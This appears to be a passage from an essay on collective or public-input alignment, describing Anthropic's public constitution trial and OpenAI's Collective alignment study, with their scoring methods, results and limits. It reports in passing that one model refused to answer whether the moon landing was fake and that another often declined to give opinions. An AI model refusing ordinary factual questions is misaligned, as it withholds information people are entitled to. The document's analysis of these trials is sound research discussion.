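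To choose among these, the researchers sorted the voters into two groups by similarity of opinion and scored each statement by multiplying the shares of the two groups that agreed with it. A statement with 90% support in one group and 80% in the other scored 0.72, just below the cutoff of about 0.723. One with 100% and 50% support scored 0.5. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* warns that this kind of process amounts to majority rule. The scoring partly addresses that objection because either group could block a statement, but it offers little protection to a small minority within either group.

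About half of the ideas in the resulting constitution overlapped with those in Anthropic's own. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people. The researchers then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The public model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions they tested and performed about as well in maths and language. When asked whether the moon landing was fake, the public model explained why the landing was real, while the model with Anthropic's constitution refused to answer.

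Public input did not measurably change which political groups' opinions the model reflected best. The public model matched every group's opinions slightly less well, probably because it more often refused to give an opinion. The trial also left out people unfamiliar with generative AI and did not settle what to do when two principles conflict.

For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked possible answers to difficult prompts. A model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with it about 80% of the time. OpenAI acknowledges that this model had already trained on data about human preferences, which may have affected how it interpreted the Spec. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual content and criticism of conspiracy theories.

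OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes, then adopted some and set others aside after an internal review. In that review, it considered risks that could not be seen in individual rankings, such as mass political persuasion. That is a fair reason to keep experts involved, but it means the public had only an advisory role in OpenAI's decisions. OpenAI also said that changes to its highest-ranking rules were less likely to succeed, and it did not check the final wording with the participants.

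Public input would be most useful against a campaign or advocacy group that claims to speak for ordinary users, because the developer could point to what a broad sample had asked for. A politician would also find it harder to fill a randomly chosen panel with supporters than to fill an open comment page. But neither trial gave the public any power over a government or an owner, and the developer could still ignore the result.
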